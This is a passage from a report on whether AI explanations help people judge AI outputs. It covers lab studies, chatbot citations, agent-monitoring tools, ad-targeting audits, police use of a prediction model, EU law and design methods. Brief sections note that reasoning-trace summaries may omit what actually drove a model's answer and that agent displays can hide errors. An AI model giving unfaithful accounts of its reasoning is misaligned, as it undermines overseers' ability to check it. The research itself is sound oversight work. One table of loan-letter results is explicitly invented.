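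The LSAT result is the most difficult case for this account. Fok and Weld had classified Bansal and colleagues' written explanations of logic questions as not allowing verification. Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that work, and students who saw them did only slightly better than students who saw the answer alone, as the account would predict. But ChatGPT-5's explanations of the same kind of question helped a great deal, perhaps because they set out the argument in a way that was easier to check. If so, whether an explanation is checkable depends on how well it is written as well as on the task, and designers could make explanations easier to check by writing them better. This is a guess made after seeing the result, because nobody measured how easy either set was to check.

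Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems whose answers participants could not verify, but participants who said they could not solve a problem still judged 58.9% of answers correctly with a reasoning trace, compared with 46.7% without any explanation. The researchers did not test this difference for significance. These participants may have been able to check a line of algebra without solving the whole problem, or may have noticed hesitant wording in the trace.

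The account fits most of the evidence, but only because it is flexible about what counts as checkable. A proper test would measure checkability beforehand. Researchers could give each explanation to a separate group, record how long they take to verify the answer and how often they succeed, and use the results to predict which explanations will help new users. If the predictions failed, that would be evidence against the account.

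The account also helps us think about our loan applicant. The applicant can compare "We recorded your debt as $12,000" with a bank statement. "Your debt lowered your result more than your income did" may be faithful, but the applicant can't check it. A letter with only the second sentence could describe the model accurately without revealing that the lender had entered the wrong debt.

### Reviews across many studies

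Reviews of the wider literature are mostly discouraging. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, cited by Marusich and colleagues, found that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve decisions more than the AI's prediction alone does. The meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite also found no significant improvement from explanations.

These averages don't rule out large benefits in particular cases, because the average effect will be small if explanations help on a few tasks and do nothing on most. A positive average also wouldn't prove that explanations help users catch errors. Fok and Weld describe a group of studies in which explanations made people more accurate, but the AI was much better than people at the task. Any explanation that persuaded people to accept more of the AI's answers would have raised their scores, and they still did no better than the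 AI alone.

Most methods never reach this kind of test. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that mentioned testing with people in terms such as "user evaluation". The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had actually evaluated an explanation method with people. (A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, gives the number as 126.)

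The true share is almost certainly higher. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test" or "feedback", so it would miss an abstract that described "an experiment with 200 participants". A position paper, *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (2025), analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. An earlier review that Suh and colleagues cite found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences evaluated explanations with users. Also, many of the 18,254 papers may never have claimed to help ordinary people.

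Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten evaluations, the share would be only 7%. They also read more closely the 237 relevant papers that mentioned testing with people and found that 109 of them (46%) included no such evaluation, a result that is harder to dismiss. Some of the evaluations they found were weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many did little more than ask whether people found the method explainable.

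The position paper likewise found most user studies inadequate, partly because they lacked a baseline or a placebo explanation. The experiments by Marusich, Palod, Cohen, Lim and their colleagues also lacked a placebo, so the mere presence of an explanation may account for some of the added acceptance and confidence.

### Explanations that no designer had adapted

Most of the explanations in these experiments were justifications written by language models. GPT-4o gave its prediction first and then justified it. DeepSeek-V3 justified another model's answers. Cohen and colleagues showed students Claude's unedited text. The heatmaps came from an explanation tool, but students who saw them were no more accurate than students who saw only the AI's answer.

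The results therefore apply most directly to chatbots that justify their own answers. They are weaker evidence about explanations that a designer could write from a tool's output, check against the model and test with users. The participants, mostly students or paid volunteers, were also judging an AI's answers to set questions, and none was a refused applicant deciding whether to dispute a decision.

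The LSAT experiment is the closest comparison with human-written explanations, and students did worse with the experts' explanations than with ChatGPT-5's. But the experts' explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' 2021 work, before ChatGPT-5 existed. The experts could explain the logic of a question, but they could not warn students about the kinds of mistakes ChatGPT-5 tends to make, as a designer who had tested the model could.

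## Explanations in products, workplaces and law

Outside the laboratory, researchers have seldom measured whether explanations improve people's decisions. They have instead watched people use chatbots, interviewed them about their work, audited a company's advertisements and spent years in a police office. This evidence is less exact than experimental evidence, but much of it concerns explanations that organisations chose to give.

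### Summaries and links in chatbots

Many chatbots show a summary of the model's reasoning trace, usually collapsed above the answer, and put links to web pages next to individual claims.

Summarizing the full trace can lose more information. A language model usually writes the summary, and it may leave out what influenced the answer. Hint tests have mostly scored full traces and final answers, so a model's good score doesn't show that the summaries in a product are faithful. To check that, a designer would have to run the same test on the summaries.

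A link lets the user check the model's answer, though it does not explain how the model reached it. According to Fok and Weld's account, a link should help people more than an explanation of the model's reasoning, provided they open it. Nielsen Norman Group, a consultancy that studies how people use websites and software, observed a participant who trusted a chatbot's citations without opening any of them.

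One participant can't show how common this is. But in a live question-answering experiment described in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random.

Trust was lower when participants checked the citations. Bad citations may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. Either way, a team would learn more from counting how many users open the links than from measuring trust.

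### Watching an agent work

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task, such as building a website, in many steps and may work for several minutes before it replies. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) from the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind interviewed 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company. They asked each person to describe two or three recent waits, which is more reliable than asking what people usually do.

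Ten of the 12 participants said they often watched the agent to catch errors. One had seen it "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped it. But most found the agent's trace hard to follow, and watching it often felt like a waste of time. One participant without a technical background couldn't evaluate the agent's work at all and said, "I basically trust it."

The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's. A separate language model reads the conversation, the agent's trace and the files it is producing, and lists choices the agent made without being asked. For a website that organises a shared meal, the list might include the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. Sidecar also suggests ideas and answers questions, but it can't change the agent's work.

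Sixteen people from a large technology company tried Sidecar in one-hour laboratory sessions. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web tools. Each person did one task with Sidecar and one with the ordinary interface, then rated both from 1 to 7.

| Median rating | Ordinary interface | With Sidecar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made progress during the wait | 2.0 | 5.0 | .004 |
| Felt involved in the AI's work | 3.5 | 5.0 | .005 |
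| Attention drifted away | 6.0 | 3.0 | .018 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | .003 |
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | .268 |
| Noticed choices the AI made unasked | 5.0 | 6.0 | .242 |

Participants also spent less of the waiting time away from the agent's browser tab with Sidecar (13%) than with the ordinary interface (35%). The measure favours Sidecar somewhat, because opening a second agent counted as leaving the tab only in the ordinary interface, where two people did so to think up a restaurant name or a logo.

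The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to explanation, and neither difference was significant. With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. In interviews, six participants said Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. One realised what kind of game the agent was building and intervened. With the ordinary interface, the same person had not understood what the agent was doing until the result appeared.

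These accounts make the benefit plausible, but Pu and colleagues don't report how many bad decisions people caught with each interface, or whether Sidecar described the agent's decisions correctly. Sidecar's model could misinterpret a trace, as a person could. Five participants also gave novelty as a reason for their interest, so that interest might fade with use.

It was clearer that the suggestions required extra effort. Participants welcomed some of the extra thinking because it was about their task, but they also had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. One participant described a loop in which a new suggestion arrived before they had finished following up the last one.

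Another participant, a designer who didn't write code, saw warnings about gaps in an algorithm. She had deliberately left such matters to the agent and would rather have known where it got the spacing or the font. An agent makes many choices that nobody asked for, and the ones a user needs to see depend on what they meant to delegate.

Showing people more of an agent's process can also make them too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 12 people each on how people review agents' work. Existing displays were verbose and hid errors, and people used a reasonable-looking process to justify relying too much on the result. In the third study, people found errors faster but had more false confidence. The samples were small, and the Sidecar study did not measure this risk.

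### Facebook's reasons for showing an advertisement

Facebook has long let users click on an advertisement to ask why they are seeing it. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues audited the answers in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). Thirty-five people installed a browser extension that collected about 26,000 different advertisements and their explanations over five months.

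The researchers couldn't tell from this collection whether the explanations were true, because only Facebook and the advertisers knew how they had chosen their audiences. So the researchers became advertisers and, in 96 successful experiments, aimed ads at users and compared the explanations with the criteria they had set.

When the researchers targeted Facebook ads at people interested in both instant messaging and mobile phones, the explanation named only one of the two interests. Facebook seemed to choose demographic facts over interests and, within the same type, the criterion that applied to the most people. If an advertiser used information from a data broker, a company that sells personal data, the explanation named the broker but not whether the information concerned income or home ownership. Location always appeared as a possible reason, even when the researchers had not specified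 one.

Explanations that favor the most common criterion tend to hide the one that narrowed the audience most. In Asia Times, Oana Goga, one of the researchers, gave the example of an advertiser who targets people who earn less than $20,000 a year and use a mobile phone. The explanation would be more likely to mention the phone than the income.

Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 users have a mobile phone and 50 have an income low enough to meet the income criterion. Of those 50, 45 have a phone, so the advertisement goes to them. Without the income criterion, it would have gone to 905 more people. Without the phone criterion, it would have gone to only five more, so "You use a mobile phone" would be a true reason but would explain almost nothing about why those 45 people saw the advertisement.

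According to Quartz, Facebook replied that it reviews ads before publication and aims to catch advertisers who try to hide their intentions. That might stop some deliberate abuse, but an honest advertiser's ad with two criteria would get the same incomplete explanation. Andreou and colleagues accept that an incomplete explanation can be useful and even preferable. Their findings suggest that a designer who can show only one reason needs a better rule for choosing it.

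By 2024, advertisers could leave more of the choice of who saw their advertisements to Facebook's owner, Meta, whose AI finds an audience without detailed criteria. For *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) asked 201 people to submit the advertisements they saw and the accompanying explanations, in three rounds about a week apart. 67% of the advertisements for local goods and services had only a generic explanation, such as that the viewer was an adult in the United States.

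Castleman and Korolova call these explanations unfaithful, but some may have correctly stated what the advertiser asked for. They left out how Meta's model picked this person from all the adults in the country. Castleman and Korolova could not tell which advertisements had used AI to select the audience, so their account of the cause is a reasonable guess.

They also tested whether users could act on what they learned. They asked a randomly chosen half of the participants to tell Facebook to show fewer ads about parenting or weight control. The table gives the average share of ads on the topic, counting partly related ones as half.

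| Topic and group | First round | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, no change made | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Parenting, chose "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Weight control, no change made | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| Weight control, chose "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |

The paper's conclusion that the control is ineffective is too strong. The differences between the groups were not significant, but only 74 people chose "See less", and for both topics they ended up with a smaller share than those who did not. The researchers had also asked participants who saw no relevant advertisements to visit relevant companies' websites, which may have caused some of the increases. The control may have a modest effect that the study was too small to detect.

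Even so, people who had asked to see less of a topic kept getting advertisements about it, and most of the explanations were too generic to show why their choice had not worked or what else they could change.

### Police staff who could not explain the predictions

Few researchers have directly studied the people who pass a model's output on to others. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, by Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, is a study of such people at the Dutch police. Between October 2016 and April 2019, one of the three researchers spent 565 hours observing intelligence officers at a station in a large city and taking part in their work. They also used 33 interviews with intelligence officers, police managers, patrol officers and the model's developers.

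The model, called the Crime Anticipation System, divided the country into small squares and predicted where and when crimes such as burglary were most likely. It showed high-risk squares in colour on a map but gave no reasons for them. Police managers decided where to send patrols but had little interest in using the map. Intelligence officers, office staff who had previously searched databases for their colleagues, interpreted it instead. The developers thought the officers didn't need to understand the model, and one said "they just get the maps."

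At first, the officers copied every prediction into a document, which took up to 168 menu selections a week. Managers found the lists too long and ignored them.

The officers then tried to find out why the model made its predictions. One of them, Fred, explained that what the police should do depended on the reason. If a square was red because of past crimes, patrols might help, but if it was red because residents were wealthy, the police should warn them to improve their locks. The officers asked the developers for a tool that showed the reasons, and one officer said that even the top three variables would be useful. The developers replied that the model was too complex for that. They supplied a list of its variables, which did not show which ones mattered for a given square.

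Without the model's reasons, the officers supplied their own. They searched police records and added details such as outdated locks, a nearby rehabilitation centre for former convicts, and suspects who had been active in the area. They also deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as burglary predictions when there had been no burglaries the week before. Their reports shrank from an average of 28 time slots and 56 locations to five time slots and two locations.

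Managers liked the new reports much better. The added details may have been true of the neighbourhood, but nobody knew whether they were related to the prediction, so the explanations were plausible without any evidence that they were faithful. The officers were also most likely to delete the predictions that surprised them, which were the ones the police could have learned something new from.

Eventually, the officers stopped relying on the model. The local IT desk built them an Excel tool that summarised past crimes without machine learning, and they based their advice on that and their own judgement. Sometimes they compared their advice with the model's output afterwards. They didn't tell the managers, because their head of department thought managers needed a clear recommendation and shouldn't be bothered with how the officers had reached it.

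By then, a report was one slide with a short piece of advice and no source. Managers usually followed the advice. They had earlier given the model much of the credit for a 47% fall in burglaries, although the researchers point out that it may have had unrelated causes. The managers couldn't judge the model because they didn't know which advice came from it.

Some of this may have been avoidable. The model was a logistic regression, which in its standard form adds up one term for each variable:

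log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₄₇x₄₇

Here p is the probability of a crime in the square, the x values are 47 facts about it, such as the time since the last burglary, and the β values are weights learned from past data. A developer can calculate how much a variable raised or lowered the prediction, compared with an average square, by subtracting the variable's average from the square's value and multiplying the difference by the variable's weight. Sorting the 47 results would have produced the top three.

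Such a list might have shown Fred whether a prediction depended mostly on past crimes or on facts about the residents. It would not have shown why burglars chose a street, and it could have divided importance arbitrarily among closely related variables. The obstacle seems to have been at least partly organisational. The developers worked in another building, met the officers about twice a year, and thought that access to police databases was all the officers needed.

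The detailed observations come from one station, though officers from elsewhere also said at regional and national meetings that the predictions needed to be replaced. The study did not test whether the officers' advice was better or worse than the model's. Police managers wanted advice to be as short as possible, and people in other occupations, such as radiologists, might have insisted on seeing the evidence.

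### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a significant decision about them is made solely by automated means. They can also ask about the decision's consequences for them.

The EU's Court of Justice clarified what this means in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that standard.

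The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company can't refuse to give an explanation simply by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

If our loan applicant lived in the EU, explaining how a smaller debt would have changed the model's estimate would come closer to this standard than providing a table of SHAP scores. A plausible reason that played no part in the decision would not meet the standard, however clearly written, because the explanation must describe what the company actually did.

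The word "solely" limits the GDPR right, but a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA narrowed that limit. The court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment. People significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

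The Act adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest for these uses. The proposal did not change the starting date of Article 86, but the article depends on that classification. As of December 2026, the GDPR is therefore the firmer basis for a claim, and a designer should check the current text of the Act before deciding whether to rely on Article 86.

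Lenders have a further duty under the EU's revised consumer credit directive, which national laws were due to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether someone can repay a loan, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and for a human to review it. None of these laws expressly requires a company to test whether people understand the explanations it gives them.

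## Turning tool output into a tested explanation

Researchers have published methods for parts of designing and testing explanations, such as collecting users' questions and simulating how readers will reason. None of the methods below comes with evidence that explanations designed with it inform people better than others do, so a company still has to test for itself whether people understand its explanations.

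### From users' questions to a first design

The question-driven process that Liao and colleagues proposed in 2021 has four steps:

1. Designers ask users what they would want to know about the AI, why they want to know it, and what a good answer would look like.
2. They sort the questions into categories, with the question bank as a checklist, and decide which to answer first. They also summarise users' reasons for asking, which become requirements for the design.
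3. Designers and engineers match each chosen category to a tool. "Why" questions lead to feature attribution, for example, and "how to be that" questions to counterfactual explanations.
4. They build a design, compare it with the requirements, preferably with users' help, and revise it.

The requirements need a separate summary because people ask the same question for different reasons. In the case Liao and colleagues describe, medical staff asked "why" to learn something new about a patient, choose what to do next, decide whether the patient needed more of their time, or judge whether a prediction was reliable. A list of risk factors might help staff learn about a patient but be useless for judging whether the prediction is reliable.

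That case began in 2020, when a team at a technology company was working with a large hospital. Their model predicted which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses and collected 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, and six asked what they could do about it. Five asked about the training data. Four asked about performance, but none mentioned a standard measure, and they instead wanted to know things like which patients the model might do worse on.

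To answer the question of what to do, the team chose a counterfactual method that listed the changes that would most reduce the predicted risk. The first display suggested eliminating risk factors such as a past emergency visit or a mood disorder. This may have been faithful to the model, but staff cannot undo a past emergency visit. The team noticed the problem when it compared the display with the requirement to help staff choose a next step. Engineers then limited the method to factors that staff could change, and the team linked many of the remaining factors to an action. For example, it linked "pneumonia risk" to ordering a vaccine and "smoking" to programmes for quitting.

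The process caught a real mistake before the display reached users. But the new display combined the model's output with medical advice from another source. The output could show that the model's prediction would fall if a risk factor disappeared. That is not evidence that the linked treatment would keep the patient out of hospital, but staff could easily think the model's output supported both claims.

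Liao and colleagues left out the final design and its last round of user research for commercial reasons, and they had no comparison team working without the process. The team that used the process also included several explainable AI researchers, which few product teams have.

Another guide, by Dhar and colleagues, starts with who needs the explanation, then covers what to explain and how to deliver it, but its example is imagined. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on how to present explanations in *Explanation User Interfaces* and built HERMES, a platform that guides designers through design and evaluation.

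### Stating what the explanation should let someone do

"Help users understand the decision" is a poor requirement because almost any design seems to meet it. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) offers a way to be more specific, with a catalogue that links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. The catalogue is based on interviews in which nine doctors and five teachers talked through an imagined decision while looking at a mock screen. The doctors chose a drug dose, and the teachers placed students in computer science courses. Of the 60 actions, 13 take place in the AI system, such as correcting an error, and 17 take place outside it, such as consulting a colleague. The other 30 are mental, such as comparing the output with what one already knows.

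A designer uses the catalogue to write down what action each piece of information should lead to, and then checks whether users take that action. Mansi and colleagues illustrate this with a system that helps welfare workers decide which reports of children at risk to investigate. Its creators might expect a risk score to change workers' decisions. If workers instead said they needed to discuss the case with someone, the team would know to add information the workers could share. The researchers did not try this example with welfare workers.

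Participants mentioned mental actions 2,190 times, compared with 200 mentions of actions in the system and 270 of actions outside it. Mansi and colleagues conclude that evaluations have neglected mental actions, which seems fair. The method may explain part of the gap, though, because people who think aloud in front of a screen that doesn't respond will mostly report thoughts. Saying that one would understand something is also not evidence that one would. The catalogue is more useful as a source of predictions to test than as a record of what people do.

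It also reports that participants did not distinguish between the AI, its explanation and the rest of the screen. If a tester says "the system makes no sense", the designer therefore has to ask which part they mean.

The doctors and teachers made decisions about other people, so their needs may differ from our refused loan applicant's. Two of the 12 kinds of information would still be useful to the applicant: how a person's own data led to the result, and how different data would have changed it. The designer could turn these into two requirements. After reading the letter, an applicant should be able to notice a wrong figure and ask for a correction, and to predict whether a changed application would succeed.

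### Simulating readers before recruiting them

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, built a program called CoXAM that simulates how people reason from two kinds of explanation. One gives a weight for each input, and the reader multiplies each input's value by its weight and adds up the results. The other is a decision tree with rules such as "if alcohol is above 11, go right".

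The researchers first listened to 24 students think aloud and identified seven strategies. When shown weights, some students did rough sums, while others ignored the size of the numbers and considered only whether each input looked high or low and which way it pushed the result. When students had to change an input to get a different result, some repeated their last change.

CoXAM chooses among these strategies by trading accuracy against time:

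value = chance of a correct answer − γ × seconds needed

Here γ is how much accuracy the simulated person would give up to save a second. Suppose one strategy is right 75% of the time and takes ten seconds, and another is right 70% of the time and takes four. The slower one has the higher value only if γ is less than about 0.8 percentage points per second. CoXAM also models memory, so simulated people can forget a weight or threshold they haven't used recently.

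To check the program, Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave 340 people an explanation of an AI that classified either wines or mushrooms. Each person predicted the AI's answer 40 times, then tried 40 times to change its answer by altering one input. People predicted 74.8% of the wine answers correctly with the rules in front of them and 63.9% from memory. Changing the answer was much harder. People who had learned the rules for wine succeeded in 26.8% of attempts, and those who had learned the weights succeeded in 43.6%.

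A designer who tests only whether people can predict a model's output could therefore miss that those people don't know how to change it. The rules probably also contributed to the problem because they only approximated the AI, so a change that crossed a threshold in the rules did not always cross the AI's actual threshold.

Across the 12 experimental conditions, CoXAM's average accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 for predicting the answer and 0.72 for changing it. The researchers had fitted the program to each participant's responses, so these figures show that it can reproduce the behaviour of people it has data on. They are weaker evidence that it can forecast how new people will handle a new explanation. The study also excluded 300 people, nearly half of those recruited, because they failed a simple comprehension check, but a lender can't exclude applicants who find its letter confusing.

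Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend CoXAM for forming hypotheses and spotting likely failures early, but they insist that studies with real users remain essential. The program covers only yes-or-no classifications from tables with six inputs. It starts from weights and thresholds already supplied in a usable form, so it can't show whether people will misread a sentence or trust it too much, and it wouldn't help a designer choose between two wordings of a loan letter. Still, the students who went only by an input's direction are a useful warning, because a letter that says "your debt lowered your result" gives readers little more than a direction.

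### Two messages for the refused applicant

Our applicant owes $12,000, and the model predicts a 20% chance of approval. Suppose the lender approves anyone at 50% or above. The attribution scores are −17.5 points for debt and −12.5 for income. For someone with the same income, the model predicts a 70% chance if the debt is under $5,000 and 20% otherwise.

The designer drafts an explanation from the attribution scores: "Your debt lowered your result more than your income did. Reducing your debt would improve your result." The designer writes a different draft from a counterfactual tool's output: "Our system would have approved your application if your debt had been under $5,000 and nothing else had changed."

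The designer then checks both drafts by rerunning the application with other debt amounts. At $9,000 and at $6,000, the result is still 20%, so the attribution draft's second sentence is false for most of the reductions an applicant might manage. The designer deletes it and adds the comparison group, so the draft now reads, "Compared with other applicants, your debt lowered your result more than your income did." The counterfactual draft passes because the result is 70% at $4,999 and 20% at $5,000.

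Both messages are now faithful. To test them on readers, the designer recruits 300 people who have not seen the case and randomly divides them into three groups. Two groups each get one of the messages, and the third gets a placebo: "Our system carefully considered all the information in your application." Everyone sees the application, the refusal and their group's message, and rates the message's helpfulness from 1 to 7. They then predict whether the model would approve each of four changed versions of the application.

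**All the results in this table are invented.** The percentages are the shares of people who predicted correctly.

| Changed application | Model's result | Placebo | Attribution message | Counterfactual message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of $9,000 | Refused | 55% | 40% | 90% |
| Debt of $6,000 | Refused | 45% | 25% | 85% |
| Debt of $4,000 | Approved | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Income $10,000 higher | Approved | 40% | 55% | 30% |
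| Average | | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Helpfulness (1 to 7) | | 3.9 | 5.6 | 4.8 |

People liked the attribution message best, but it helped them predict the model no better than the placebo did. They seem to have concluded that any cut in debt would help. This made them right more often about a debt of $4,000 and wrong more often about $6,000 and $9,000. An applicant who made the same mistake might spend a year paying off $3,000 and get refused again. The designer should drop this message in its current form, despite its rating.

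Only 30% of people who read the counterfactual message realised that a higher income would have been enough, perhaps because the message mentions only debt and they assumed that nothing else mattered. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on each percentage is up to about 10 points, so the gap between 30% and the placebo's 40% could be chance. But 70% of readers were wrong about something an applicant might well act on, which is reason enough to mention income.

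The averages also depend on the choice of questions. Three of the four were about debt, and the counterfactual message states the debt threshold. If all four had been about income, the attribution message might have scored higher. To avoid biasing the test, the designer should choose the questions before writing the drafts, based on what applicants can probably change.

After these results, the designer might write:

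> We did not approve your application. The main reasons were that your debt was too high and your income too low. We recorded your debt as $12,000. If that is wrong, you can tell us and we will look at your application again. Our system would have approved this application if your debt had been under $5,000 or your income $10,000 higher, with nothing else changed. We can't promise that result if you apply later, because your other details or our system may have changed.

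This version needs a test with new people, since two thresholds may be harder to understand than one. It also needs a test that doesn't ask people to make predictions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, warn that prediction tests can give more optimistic results than tests of real decisions, because they force people to pay attention to the explanation. The designer could give testers the letter and a bank statement that shows a debt of $4,000, then, without mentioning the debt, ask what they would do next. The share who say they would ask for a correction would show whether the letter meets the other requirement.

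The lender's lawyers would have to confirm that the letter meets the notification rules, and the designer would have to rerun the checks whenever the lender updated the model. Software would produce the figures for each applicant, so the designer should check a sample of letters that includes unusual cases.

### Making people think before they accept

Unlike the applicant, who receives a decision, a loan officer who sees the model's advice has to decide whether to accept it. Some designs include a step that makes people think for themselves before they can accept an answer, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function.

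Buçinca and colleagues tested three kinds of forcing step on 199 people whose task was to make meals healthier. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them by estimating the change in carbohydrates and flavour. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

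| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Based on the averages, people with a forcing step seem to have done slightly worse when the AI was right, picking the right ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%. Whether a forcing step is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It might suit a loan officer if wrongly refusing someone is worse than taking longer over an easy case.

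People also found the system more complex when it included a forcing step. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so satisfaction ratings would have misled a designer here too.

The forcing steps mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the steps raised their share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups, however, got much better at picking the right ingredient.

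The wording of a prompt also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

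The questions about assumptions reduced acceptance of faulty work the most, without adding to people's mental load. Users found the "what if" questions more helpful, though. Asking both kinds may have been no better than asking one, or even worse.

Dropout may have affected the result for assumptions. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in rotation, but 60 people finished in the group without prompts and only 45 in the group with questions about assumptions. At least 14 people must therefore have dropped out of the assumptions group. If the least patient people left, those who remained would have caught more errors even without the questions.

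A reasonable forcing step for a loan officer would be to record a provisional decision before seeing the model's advice, then answer one question about an assumption behind the advice, such as whether the recorded debt is up to date. An officer who handles hundreds of applications might soon answer without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, which would also make them less annoying for the officer.

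### When to show no explanation

Teams often compare several explanations without checking whether any of them is better than no explanation. That check is easy to add, and its result is hard to predict, since Cohen and colleagues found that explanations helped students with law-school questions but not with visual puzzles.

The evidence favours leaving out an explanation when a test finds that people accept more answers, or feel surer of them, without getting better at spotting errors. The same applies if a placebo explanation does just as well. A designer should also leave out an explanation that fails when checked against the model. The screen space could instead be used for something users can check, such as the data the model used or a link to a source.

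*To Trust or to Think* doesn't settle this question, because everyone in the study who saw the AI's advice could also see an explanation. Its results do suggest hiding the advice itself in some cases. People without AI picked the right ingredient in 49% of the cases the AI got wrong, far more often than people who had its help. But people without AI did worse overall, so hiding the advice would help only if the designer could tell in advance which answers were likely to be wrong.

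If reasons didn't improve loan officers' decisions, a lender could reasonably give the officers only the model's result. It would still have to give specific reasons to a refused applicant, who has a legal right to them and needs them to find a mistake in the file.
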